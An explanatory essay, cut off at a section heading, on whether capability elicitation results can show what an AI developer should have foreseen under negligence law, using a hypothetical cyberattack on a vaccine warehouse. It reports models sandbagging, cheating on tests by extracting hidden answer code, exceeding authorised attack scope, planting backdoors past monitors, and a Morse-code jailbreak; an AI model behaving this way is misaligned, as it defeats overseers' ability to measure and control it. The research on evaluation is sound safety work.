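# Can capability elicitation establish what an AI developer should have foreseen?

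## What are capability elicitation and legal foreseeability?

Capability elicitation means drawing out the most that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Courts judge foreseeability after harm has occurred, by asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. If a model contributes to harm and the injured party sues its developer, test results are the natural evidence of what the developer could have anticipated. How useful that evidence is depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

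In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Before release, the company wants to know whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Its safety team picks forty capture-the-flag exercises, practice puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak computer system to find hidden text. The team types each exercise into a chat window and takes the model's first answer. The model solves three, all of them easy, and refuses several others on the grounds that hacking is wrong. The company states in its release documents that the model offers attackers little help, and puts it on sale.

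Four months later, a customer connects the same model to software that lets it run commands, read their output, keep notes and start again when an approach fails. After several hundred attempts, the model gains access to the refrigeration controls of a cold-storage warehouse. The customer shuts off the cooling, and several million dollars' worth of vaccines spoil. The customer has no money, so the warehouse owner, who also owned the vaccines, sues the developer.

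On the day of release, the developer knew that its model had solved three of forty exercises in a chat window. What it should have known is harder to determine, because that depends on what a more thorough test would have shown and whether the developer ought to have run one.

### What testers mean by capability and elicitation

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey backed by 29 governments, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". That qualification matters a good deal in the warehouse case, because the conditions of the test and the attack had little in common. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the behaviour of AI systems, uses a more demanding definition, in which a capability is a latent property of the system that can't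 be observed directly but explains and predicts success across many tasks. Under that definition, a test score is evidence about the capability, but it may be poor evidence.

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A locksmith can open the neighbours' front door but may have no tendency to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* warns that existing measures of propensity often confuse it with capability or with refusals. The developer's forty exercises were meant to test capability, but when the model refused one, the team learned how it behaves in a chat window and almost nothing about whether it could have solved the puzzle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, recommends assessing propensities as well as capabilities to judge how likely a capability is to cause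 harm.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Such tests cover cyberattacks, and the *Singapore Consensus* also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats these evaluations as separate from measurements of "generic safety". A model that is polite, accurate and free of slurs can still have dangerous capabilities.

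The result of such an evaluation applies to the setting in which the model was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls this setting the operational context. It includes how the tester reaches the model (through a chat assistant, say, or a direct programming connection), the configuration, the auxiliary tools, the computing hardware, and the budget of text or queries available to the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, concludes that a claim about capability that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration. A score of three out of forty, for example, needs the added detail that the model was tested in a chat window, without tools, and judged on its first answer only.

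Red-teaming is less structured than an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks. People or programs act as adversaries and look for harmful behaviour, often by searching for inputs that cause it. A red team in the warehouse case might have told the model that the exercise was homework for a security course, to see whether it would stop refusing. Prompts that get round a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks. Red-teaming produces a list of failures rather than a score, and the length of the list depends on the skill and patience of the people who compile it.

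Elicitation is what closes the distance between a casual test and a serious one. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as work to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, and gives a list of techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts;
- access to a command line, a programming environment or the internet;
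- several attempts at the same problem, from which the tester keeps the best;
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers.

Testers can also elicit capabilities by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on additional data. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a group that evaluates AI models, advises testers to aim for the full capabilities that are likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts" of enhancement after training. Deciding what amount is plausible takes judgement, and someone would have to defend that judgement in court.

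Underelicitation is testing that draws out less than the model can do, and the elicitation gap is the size of the shortfall. If the developer had given its model a command line and a hundred attempts per exercise, and the score had risen from three to twenty-five, the gap in the original test would have been at least twenty-two exercises. It could have been larger, because a better set-up might have raised the score further.

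Three more terms come up when developers describe their tests. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The customer in the warehouse case added scaffolding without changing the model itself. A helpful-only model is a version trained without refusals, which testers use to examine abilities that refusals would hide in the released version. Using one makes sense if, as METR holds, an ethical refusal is not a real limit on ability because a little fine-tuning will probably remove it. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, including what the red team found. In a lawsuit, it is likely to be one of the first documents the other side reads.

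### The elements of a negligence claim

The warehouse owner's most obvious claim is negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Each US state has its own tort law, made mostly by judges, but the fifty versions are similar. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone, including AI developers, owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

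A negligence claim has five elements, and the owner must prove all of them. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of negligence law and autonomous AI systems, Abungu (2026) finds that American courts examine foreseeability at three of these elements: duty, breach and proximate cause.

| Element | What it means in the warehouse case | Does foreseeability matter? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
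| Duty | The developer owed the owner reasonable care | In most states | Judge |
| Breach | The developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have | Yes | Jury |
| Factual cause | But for that lapse, the vaccines would not have spoiled | No | Jury |
| Proximate cause | The loss is close enough to the risks that the lapse created | Yes | Jury |
| Injury | The owner suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation | No | Jury |

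Judges sometimes decide questions that would normally go to the jury. They can do so when the evidence could reasonably support only one answer, or when a case has no jury.

At the duty stage, the judge asks whether the law required this kind of defendant to take care towards this kind of plaintiff. Most state courts consider foreseeability here, often as the most important factor. Others, including those of Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed it from the duty question. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute (a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars), takes the same position. According to Steenson (2023), the Restatement, adopted in 2010, moves foreseeability from duty to breach. It also replaces the phrase "proximate cause" with "scope of liability".

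Where the law places foreseeability determines whether a judge or a jury decides it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, a 1928 New York case, a railway guard knocked loose a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. This ended the case as a matter of law. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that foreseeability belonged under proximate cause, where a jury would weigh it.

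To decide breach, or whether the defendant fell short of reasonable care, jurors consider how likely injury would have seemed to a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might have been, and what precautions were available. In most states they need not find that the exact injury was foreseeable. In an example Abungu takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both are equally negligent because they ran the same range of risks, although they will owe very different damages.

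To decide proximate cause, the jury looks at the actual injury and asks whether it was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail if nobody could have expected the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim. Courts differ on how closely the harm must match what a defendant could foresee. The warehouse case is more complicated because the customer did the damage on purpose. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause", which relieves the defendant of liability if the misuse was unforeseeable.

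California's courts draw a similar line between judge and jury. The notes to the state's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 400. Negligence*, quote a 2018 decision under which the jury considers foreseeability in deciding whether the particular defendant was negligent and whether that negligence was the proximate cause of the injury. In deciding whether there was a duty, the judge considers more generally whether a category of conduct is likely enough to lead to a kind of harm.

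### What the developer knew and what it should have known

A reasonable person can foresee only what the available facts suggest. Abungu notes that courts assessing breach look at what the defendant "actually knew or should have known at the time".

Actual knowledge is what the developer knew. In the warehouse case, that includes the score of three out of forty. It also includes how the team ran the test, because the people who typed exercises into a chat window knew they had supplied no tools. If an engineer had told a colleague in a message that the model did far better with a command line, that would count too, regardless of what was in the system card.

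Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the developer as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. Suppose that any careful developer would have tested the model with a command line and several attempts, and that the model would then have scored twenty-five. A court could treat this developer as though it had seen that score, even though its files contain no record of one. Reasonable care does not require finding everything that the world's best tester might have found. The jury must also judge what the developer should have known at the time of release, setting aside the fact that the model later broke into the warehouse.

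### Liability without negligence

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all due care. The traditional examples are abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably add developing the most capable AI systems to this list, but observe that courts are generally hesitant to extend it. If a court did add it, the thoroughness of the developer's testing would matter much less to the warehouse owner's claim, because the owner would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

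Product liability concerns defects in products, including unsafe designs and missing warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state. This is more accurate than the common description of it as strict. Product liability applies only if a product caused the harm, and in 2024 they reported that software usually didn't seem to count as a product unless it was part of a physical object. By 2026 Abungu saw courts and policymakers as increasingly open to treating AI systems as products, and cited a 2025 federal decision in Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Foreseeability does not play the same structural role in product liability as in negligence, and negligence claims remain available whether or not an AI system counts as a product.

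### Two questions about a test result

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm. The warehouse case is harder because the developer did test for the danger and has a result. Whether that result helps or hurts the developer depends on two separate questions.

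If the model had solved thirty of the forty exercises, the owner's lawyer would show the jury that score as proof that the developer foresaw the break-in. Does knowing that a model can do something amount to foreseeing that somebody will use it to do harm? Because the model solved only three, the developer's lawyer wants the jury to see the score. Does a low score excuse a developer for failing to foresee what a better test would have revealed?

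## How is elicitation done, and what can a result show?

The developer in the warehouse case took four steps, although nobody there may have thought of them as separate. It worried about cyberattacks, picked forty exercises to stand in for them, typed the exercises into a chat window, and concluded that attackers would get little help. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer breaks the typical capability evaluation into the same four steps:

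1. Specify a risk metric, a number that tracks the harm in question.
2. Construct a proxy task, which resembles what someone would have to do to cause the harm, or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the model's capabilities on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from the result to the risk metric.

Clymer's example is a study of whether a model would plant backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in its developer's code. The risk metric depends on how many backdoors the model inserts over a whole deployment. For the proxy task, researchers wrote programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while monitors check its work. A red team prompted the model to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers used statistics and game theory to estimate how many backdoors might get through in real use.

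A sensible risk metric for the warehouse developer would have been the number of break-ins a month that customers could carry out with the model's help. Capture-the-flag exercises are a reasonable proxy for some of the skills involved, but they are designed to be solvable, whereas a real refrigeration system may have no exploitable flaw. The developer's elicitation was poor, and its extrapolation was worse, because it drew a conclusion about attackers in general from a score the model got in a chat window.

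Extrapolation can fail even after good elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Attackers don't draw their tasks from a standard set, so the score may not predict how well the model would do on those tasks.

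### METR's protocol for sorting failures

METR published the first detailed public protocol for elicitation in March 2024. Under its guidelines, testers start by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and by giving it, at a minimum, room to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can read, and a way to keep track of a long task.

The testers use two sets of tasks. On the development set, they can watch the model fail, change the prompts or software, and try again as often as they like. The score comes from the test set. Keeping the sets separate guards against a set-up that works only on the tasks the testers practised on.

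Most of the protocol concerns what to do when the model fails. METR sorts failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are an ethical refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, say, or can't make use of something it read earlier.
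- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that may cause trouble on other tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but if the testers tell it to hurry, it may make careless mistakes elsewhere.

Testers correct spurious failures even during the final test. They can rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. They make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the development set, but leave any that appear in the final test. They can treat a trade-off as spurious, or work on it before the final test and accept whatever failures remain. They can stop work on the development set once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

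Sorting failures as real or spurious can change a score a good deal. Suppose that eight of the warehouse developer's thirty-seven failures were refusals. Counting them as successes would raise the score from three to eleven, before anyone had given the model a command line. METR acknowledges that testers will overestimate the model if they treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they overlook easy fixes. It offers a rule of thumb for habits such as refusing or giving up early. Such a failure is probably spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it.

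METR also lists warning signs. If the model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be at fault. If its score on one task jumps between 0 and 9 from run to run, the task may be ambiguous or the software unstable. If the score falls after researchers use their discretion to exclude or repeat runs, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. An outsider can check much of this by reading the transcripts. The testers end by stating that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically.

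METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or shown by experiment that the kinds of failure form natural groups. It released the material as version 0.1 and hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. A lawyer who called the protocol an established industry standard in 2024 would overstate its status.

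### Practice in 2025 and 2026

METR still works in roughly this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model should complete half the time. Staff first elicit the model on a small development set, where they choose the scaffolding and fix spurious failures. They then run every task in a larger test set six times, for a total of about a thousand runs. Afterwards they look for runs that ended because the budget was too small, and for reward hacks, in which the model gets the score without doing the task as intended. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

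METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The UK AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and record both positive and negative results, so that colleagues don't repeat unsuccessful attempts. The Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change. It also varies the elicitation to represent different attackers, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power.

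Researchers at the Institute have since studied how much computation a test should allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 to 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at tasks in software, mathematics and medicine, which was ten to a thousand times the usual budget. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the experiment it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been received.

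McFadyen and colleagues deliberately chose simple methods, and describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. Scores on several sets of tasks kept rising well past the usual budgets. They recommend reporting a curve of performance against computation, because a score at a single budget may be low only because the model ran out of tokens. The low end of the curve also shows what an attacker with little money could do.

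AI companies now give some outside testers much more than chat access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version described as "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffolding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. When a model fails a task, a tester who can read its reasoning has a better chance of telling whether it was confused, gave up or decided not to help.

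### What users could extract and what the model might do

Clymer separates two purposes of elicitation that use much the same techniques. The first is to put an upper limit on what human users could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The red team stands in for those users, and if it is at least as capable as they are, its best result should be at least as dangerous as theirs. The second is to put an upper limit on what the model itself might do when its inputs after release differ from those in the test. For this purpose, the testers need a version of the model that performs at least as well as the released model ever will.

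Neither kind of bound holds without assumptions. These are the main ones, drawn from Clymer's analysis, with ways in which each could turn out to be false:

| What the testers do | What has to be true | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stand in for human users | They match those users in skill, labour and tools | A government agency puts in far more work than the red team did |
| Stand in for human users | Methods stay the same, or the testers repeat the test when methods improve | Someone publishes better scaffolding after release |
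| Stand in for human users | The model stays on the developer's servers | A thief copies the model and fine-tunes it |
| Prompt a helpful-only model | They have listed the habits that could lower its score | The model imitates how a person would do the task, although another approach would suit it better |
| Prompt a helpful-only model | Its training removed most of those habits, and the others are unlikely | A habit appears only on the dangerous task |
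| Fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks | If it would underperform in the test, it also underperforms in training | The training set is too small to include the task that matters |
| Fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks | Training penalises underperformance | Human graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best |
| Fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks | The penalty then removes the underperformance | The developer can afford only a handful of expert demonstrations |

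The bound on human users is easier to assess because it depends on comparing people and resources. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and most of whom would be more skilled. No red team can match the whole machine-learning research community, so a developer has to repeat its tests as published methods improve. In the warehouse case, one customer with scaffolding and several hundred attempts did more work than the safety team, so the team's test could not have bounded what that customer would achieve.

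Barnett and Thiergart agree that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse in this way, particularly if they have helpful-only models or fine-tuning access that attackers lack. But in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important routes to harm or drawing out too little of what models could do, and they doubted that testers could match a state attacker.

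Bounding the model's own behaviour is harder. In Clymer's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model does badly at one of the test tasks, colluding with another AI system. It may be unable to do better, or it may be underperforming on that task alone, which training on the first five tasks would not have corrected. Models might do this deliberately, which is called sandbagging, but a low score can also have more ordinary causes. For example, the AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training such a model to imitate the experts could easily make it perform worse.

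Unusual inputs can expose behaviour that tests missed. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after its release.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a test system, the result shows that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of tokens, misread an ambiguous instruction, lacked a tool or been unlucky. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be much higher.

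Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. They mean a bound on everything the model could do with any training or scaffolding, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Clymer defines elicitation as a procedure that does produce an upper bound, but a narrower one. It applies to particular people and a particular deployment, and only if the assumptions in the table hold. Such a bound may be enough for a developer that wants to know what its customers could do next month. Even so, Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

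Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Clymer mainly about AI systems that act on their own. They argue that such a system might use abilities its testers never found, and that fine-tuning can't draw out skills for which humans have no examples to train on. Clymer thinks some of these difficulties are manageable and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

Successful results also need careful interpretation. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those runs were discarded, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for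 the last estimate. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. In a hacking test, however, a model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated a relevant ability, even if the task was designed to measure something else.

It can also be unclear which part of a system produced a successful result. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a program around a very small language model to search for nine weaknesses they had planted in some software. The program included a pattern detector, a hand-made collection of attacks and a tool that confirmed crashes. The full system found all nine weaknesses. Without the hand-made parts, the model caused none of the nine crashes and cited the right line of code for only two. Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the scaffolding and the test protocol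 together. The warehouse developer's lawyer could use this result to argue that the customer's software did the hacking. The owner's lawyer would want both the developer's model and a weaker one run inside that software, so that the results could be compared.

### What sixty failures can rule out

Testers can calculate only the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance. Suppose a model fails the same exercise 60 times, starting afresh each time. If the runs are independent and its true chance of success on each is *p*, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, which statisticians call the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were any higher, 60 failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

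A success rate of up to about 5% is therefore compatible with a perfect record of failure. Lower rates are very likely to go unnoticed:

| True success rate per run | Chance of no success in 60 runs | Average number of successes in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 500 |
| 2% | 30% | 200 |
| 1% | 55% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 1 |

If the true success rate were 0.1%, the testers would almost certainly see no successes, but 10,000 attempts by customers would produce about ten. One customer who tried 500 times would have a 39% chance of at least one success. How much this matters depends on the harm. An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if they can tell when an attempt has worked and can easily keep trying without setting off an alarm.

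If a model fails every run, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. With few runs, this approximation is inaccurate and the exact limits are very loose. METR gives each task six runs, and if all six fail, the upper limit for that task is 39%. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs, which gives a limit of 45% if all five fail. Neither group relies on a single task, and a pattern across a hundred tasks is much more informative. But the average describes the set of tasks, and a model that fails most of them may still be good at one.

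A single success in 60 runs shows that the model can do the exercise in that set-up, provided that it didn't cheat. But it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 9%.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of propensity. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A drop of that size is unlikely to be luck unless there were only a few runs. How close to zero GPT-6 Astra's true rate must be depends on the number of runs. Zero in 60 would leave room for a true rate of 5%, and zero in 3,000 would leave room for 0.1%.

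All of these limits describe how often the model would succeed if the testers repeated exactly the same test. They allow for chance but not for better methods. Suppose the warehouse developer had typed one exercise into the chat window 6,000 times without a success. The upper limit would have been 0.05%, but the model might still have solved the exercise half the time with a command line. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the scaffolding. A confidence interval from the worst set-up would not have included the result from the best.

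Independence can fail as well. If a bug cut off the instructions in all 60 runs, the testers have found one bug 60 times.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can't always run a model thousands of times, and a popular model will receive billions of requests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from small samples. Most of this work measures how often models that usually refuse harmful requests fail to refuse them. It provides less evidence about whether a model has a difficult skill.

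*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A refusal looks like a failed attempt to the tester, but the same question may still have a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the question's elicitation probability. Most of the danger tends to come from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger group of users will come across questions with higher probabilities than those the testers tried.

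The method extrapolates from the test questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of questions.

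Suppose that the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If this trend holds, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst question in 10,000 would have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 would reach about 1.7%. A tester who had tried only the first thousand questions, once each, would probably have seen only refusals.

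Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. An error of up to a factor of ten is large by most standards, but a forecast with that error is far more informative than test results that are all zero.

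Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most a thousand times larger than their tests, but real deployments may be millions of times larger. They also assumed that the questions asked after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers and customers who put the model to new uses would both violate that assumption.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, because sampling whole answers took a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a way to study whole answers with less compute. They first show that sampling one answer per question can be misleading. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful questions without using jailbreaks. It gave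 a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000.

Their more efficient method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. Fifty occurrences in 500 samples therefore give the correct estimate of 0.01%. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing the answer even once. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

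Small changes in wording had very large effects. Phi-4, another open model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. An innocent-looking paraphrase raised that chance to 19%. Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for one question is a poor guide to deployment, although estimates for many questions did predict the worst result among paraphrases they had held back. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside expert in a lawsuit might not. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

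Other researchers are working on still rarer events. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare stages and multiplies their probabilities, much as six successive 1-in-10 chances make one in a million. It also proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which would suit safety testing because underestimating a risk there does more harm.

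OpenAI has started to forecast from realistic use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated deployment, using internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. This makes the test questions more like real ones, at least for uses that resemble those inside OpenAI. But a forecast built from the warehouse developer's chat logs would have included no examples of a model running commands in a loop for several hundred attempts.

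## Does proof that a model can do harm make the harm legally foreseeable?

Suppose the warehouse developer had tested its model well, giving it a command line and plenty of attempts, and the model had solved thirty of the forty exercises. The developer would then have known at release that its model could break into computer systems. But a seller can know that a product could be used for a crime without expecting a particular buyer to commit one, as a hardware shop does when it sells bolt cutters. The warehouse owner would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have expected somebody to use the model for a break-in and cause the kind of loss that the spoiled vaccines represent.

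### From a test score to an expected loss

A capability test measures how often a model succeeds when somebody uses it to attempt a break-in. To estimate how many break-ins will follow a release, the developer also needs to know how many customers will try, how many of them will get past the safeguards, and how many could have managed without the model. These invented figures describe two developers whose models have identical test scores:

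| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who attempt a break-in each year | 120 | 120 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who succeed with the model | 50% | 50% |
| Share of successful attackers who needed the model | 50% | 50% |
| Extra break-ins a year | 3 | 0.03 |
| Expected loss at $2 million each | $6 million | $60,000 |

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose each developer could pay $1 million a year for monitoring that would prevent half of the extra break-ins. The first would avoid $3 million in expected losses, so not paying would be careless. The second would avoid only $30,000 and could reasonably decline.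 Few juries do this arithmetic, and no developer knows the first figure in the table with any precision.

Safeguards can also count against a developer. A developer that trained its model to refuse requests for help with hacking evidently expected some customers to make such requests.

As similar models spread, the share of attackers who needed a particular one will probably shrink. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities might then help network defenders more than attackers, though this is an open empirical question. But the spread of these models also makes misuse easier to foresee. Once attackers routinely use AI, no developer can claim to be surprised when a customer uses its model for an attack, even if the customer could have done nearly as much with another model.

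### When a customer commits the crime

Under the modern approach to intervening causes, a customer's crime relieves the developer of liability only if the crime was unforeseeable. Courts were once much more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, part of a law-school casebook, describes this change in cases about landlords, who once had considerable immunity. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked and robbed a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had let security lapse even though it knew that assaults and robberies in the building were increasing.

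The landlord in *Kline* knew about actual crimes. Finding that a model can solve thirty exercises is more like finding that a burglar could force the front door. Reports that customers had already misused an earlier model would be closer to what the landlord knew, and would probably persuade a jury more easily.

Courts consider policy as well as prediction. CALI quotes a New Hampshire decision under which liability ultimately depends on whether protecting the plaintiff matters more to society than shielding the defendant from extended liability. That judgement often favours ordinary commerce. A comment in the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, accepts that it may be "somewhat foreseeable" that some car buyers will drive irresponsibly and some gun buyers will misuse their guns. Even so, judges should consider the policy implications before sending such claims to a jury. Courts have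 held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences.

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible to hold the developer liable merely for releasing the model, but also indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, and would demand more caution as the danger increases. A model that can attack critical infrastructure largely by itself calls for a stronger justification than one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and a model that finds flaws in simple code calls for a weaker justification than either.

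The warehouse developer chose to test for cyberattacks, so it had thought of this kind of misuse before anybody committed it. It would gain little by pointing out that no developer could anticipate all the many ways people can misuse a general-purpose model.

### How specific must foresight be?

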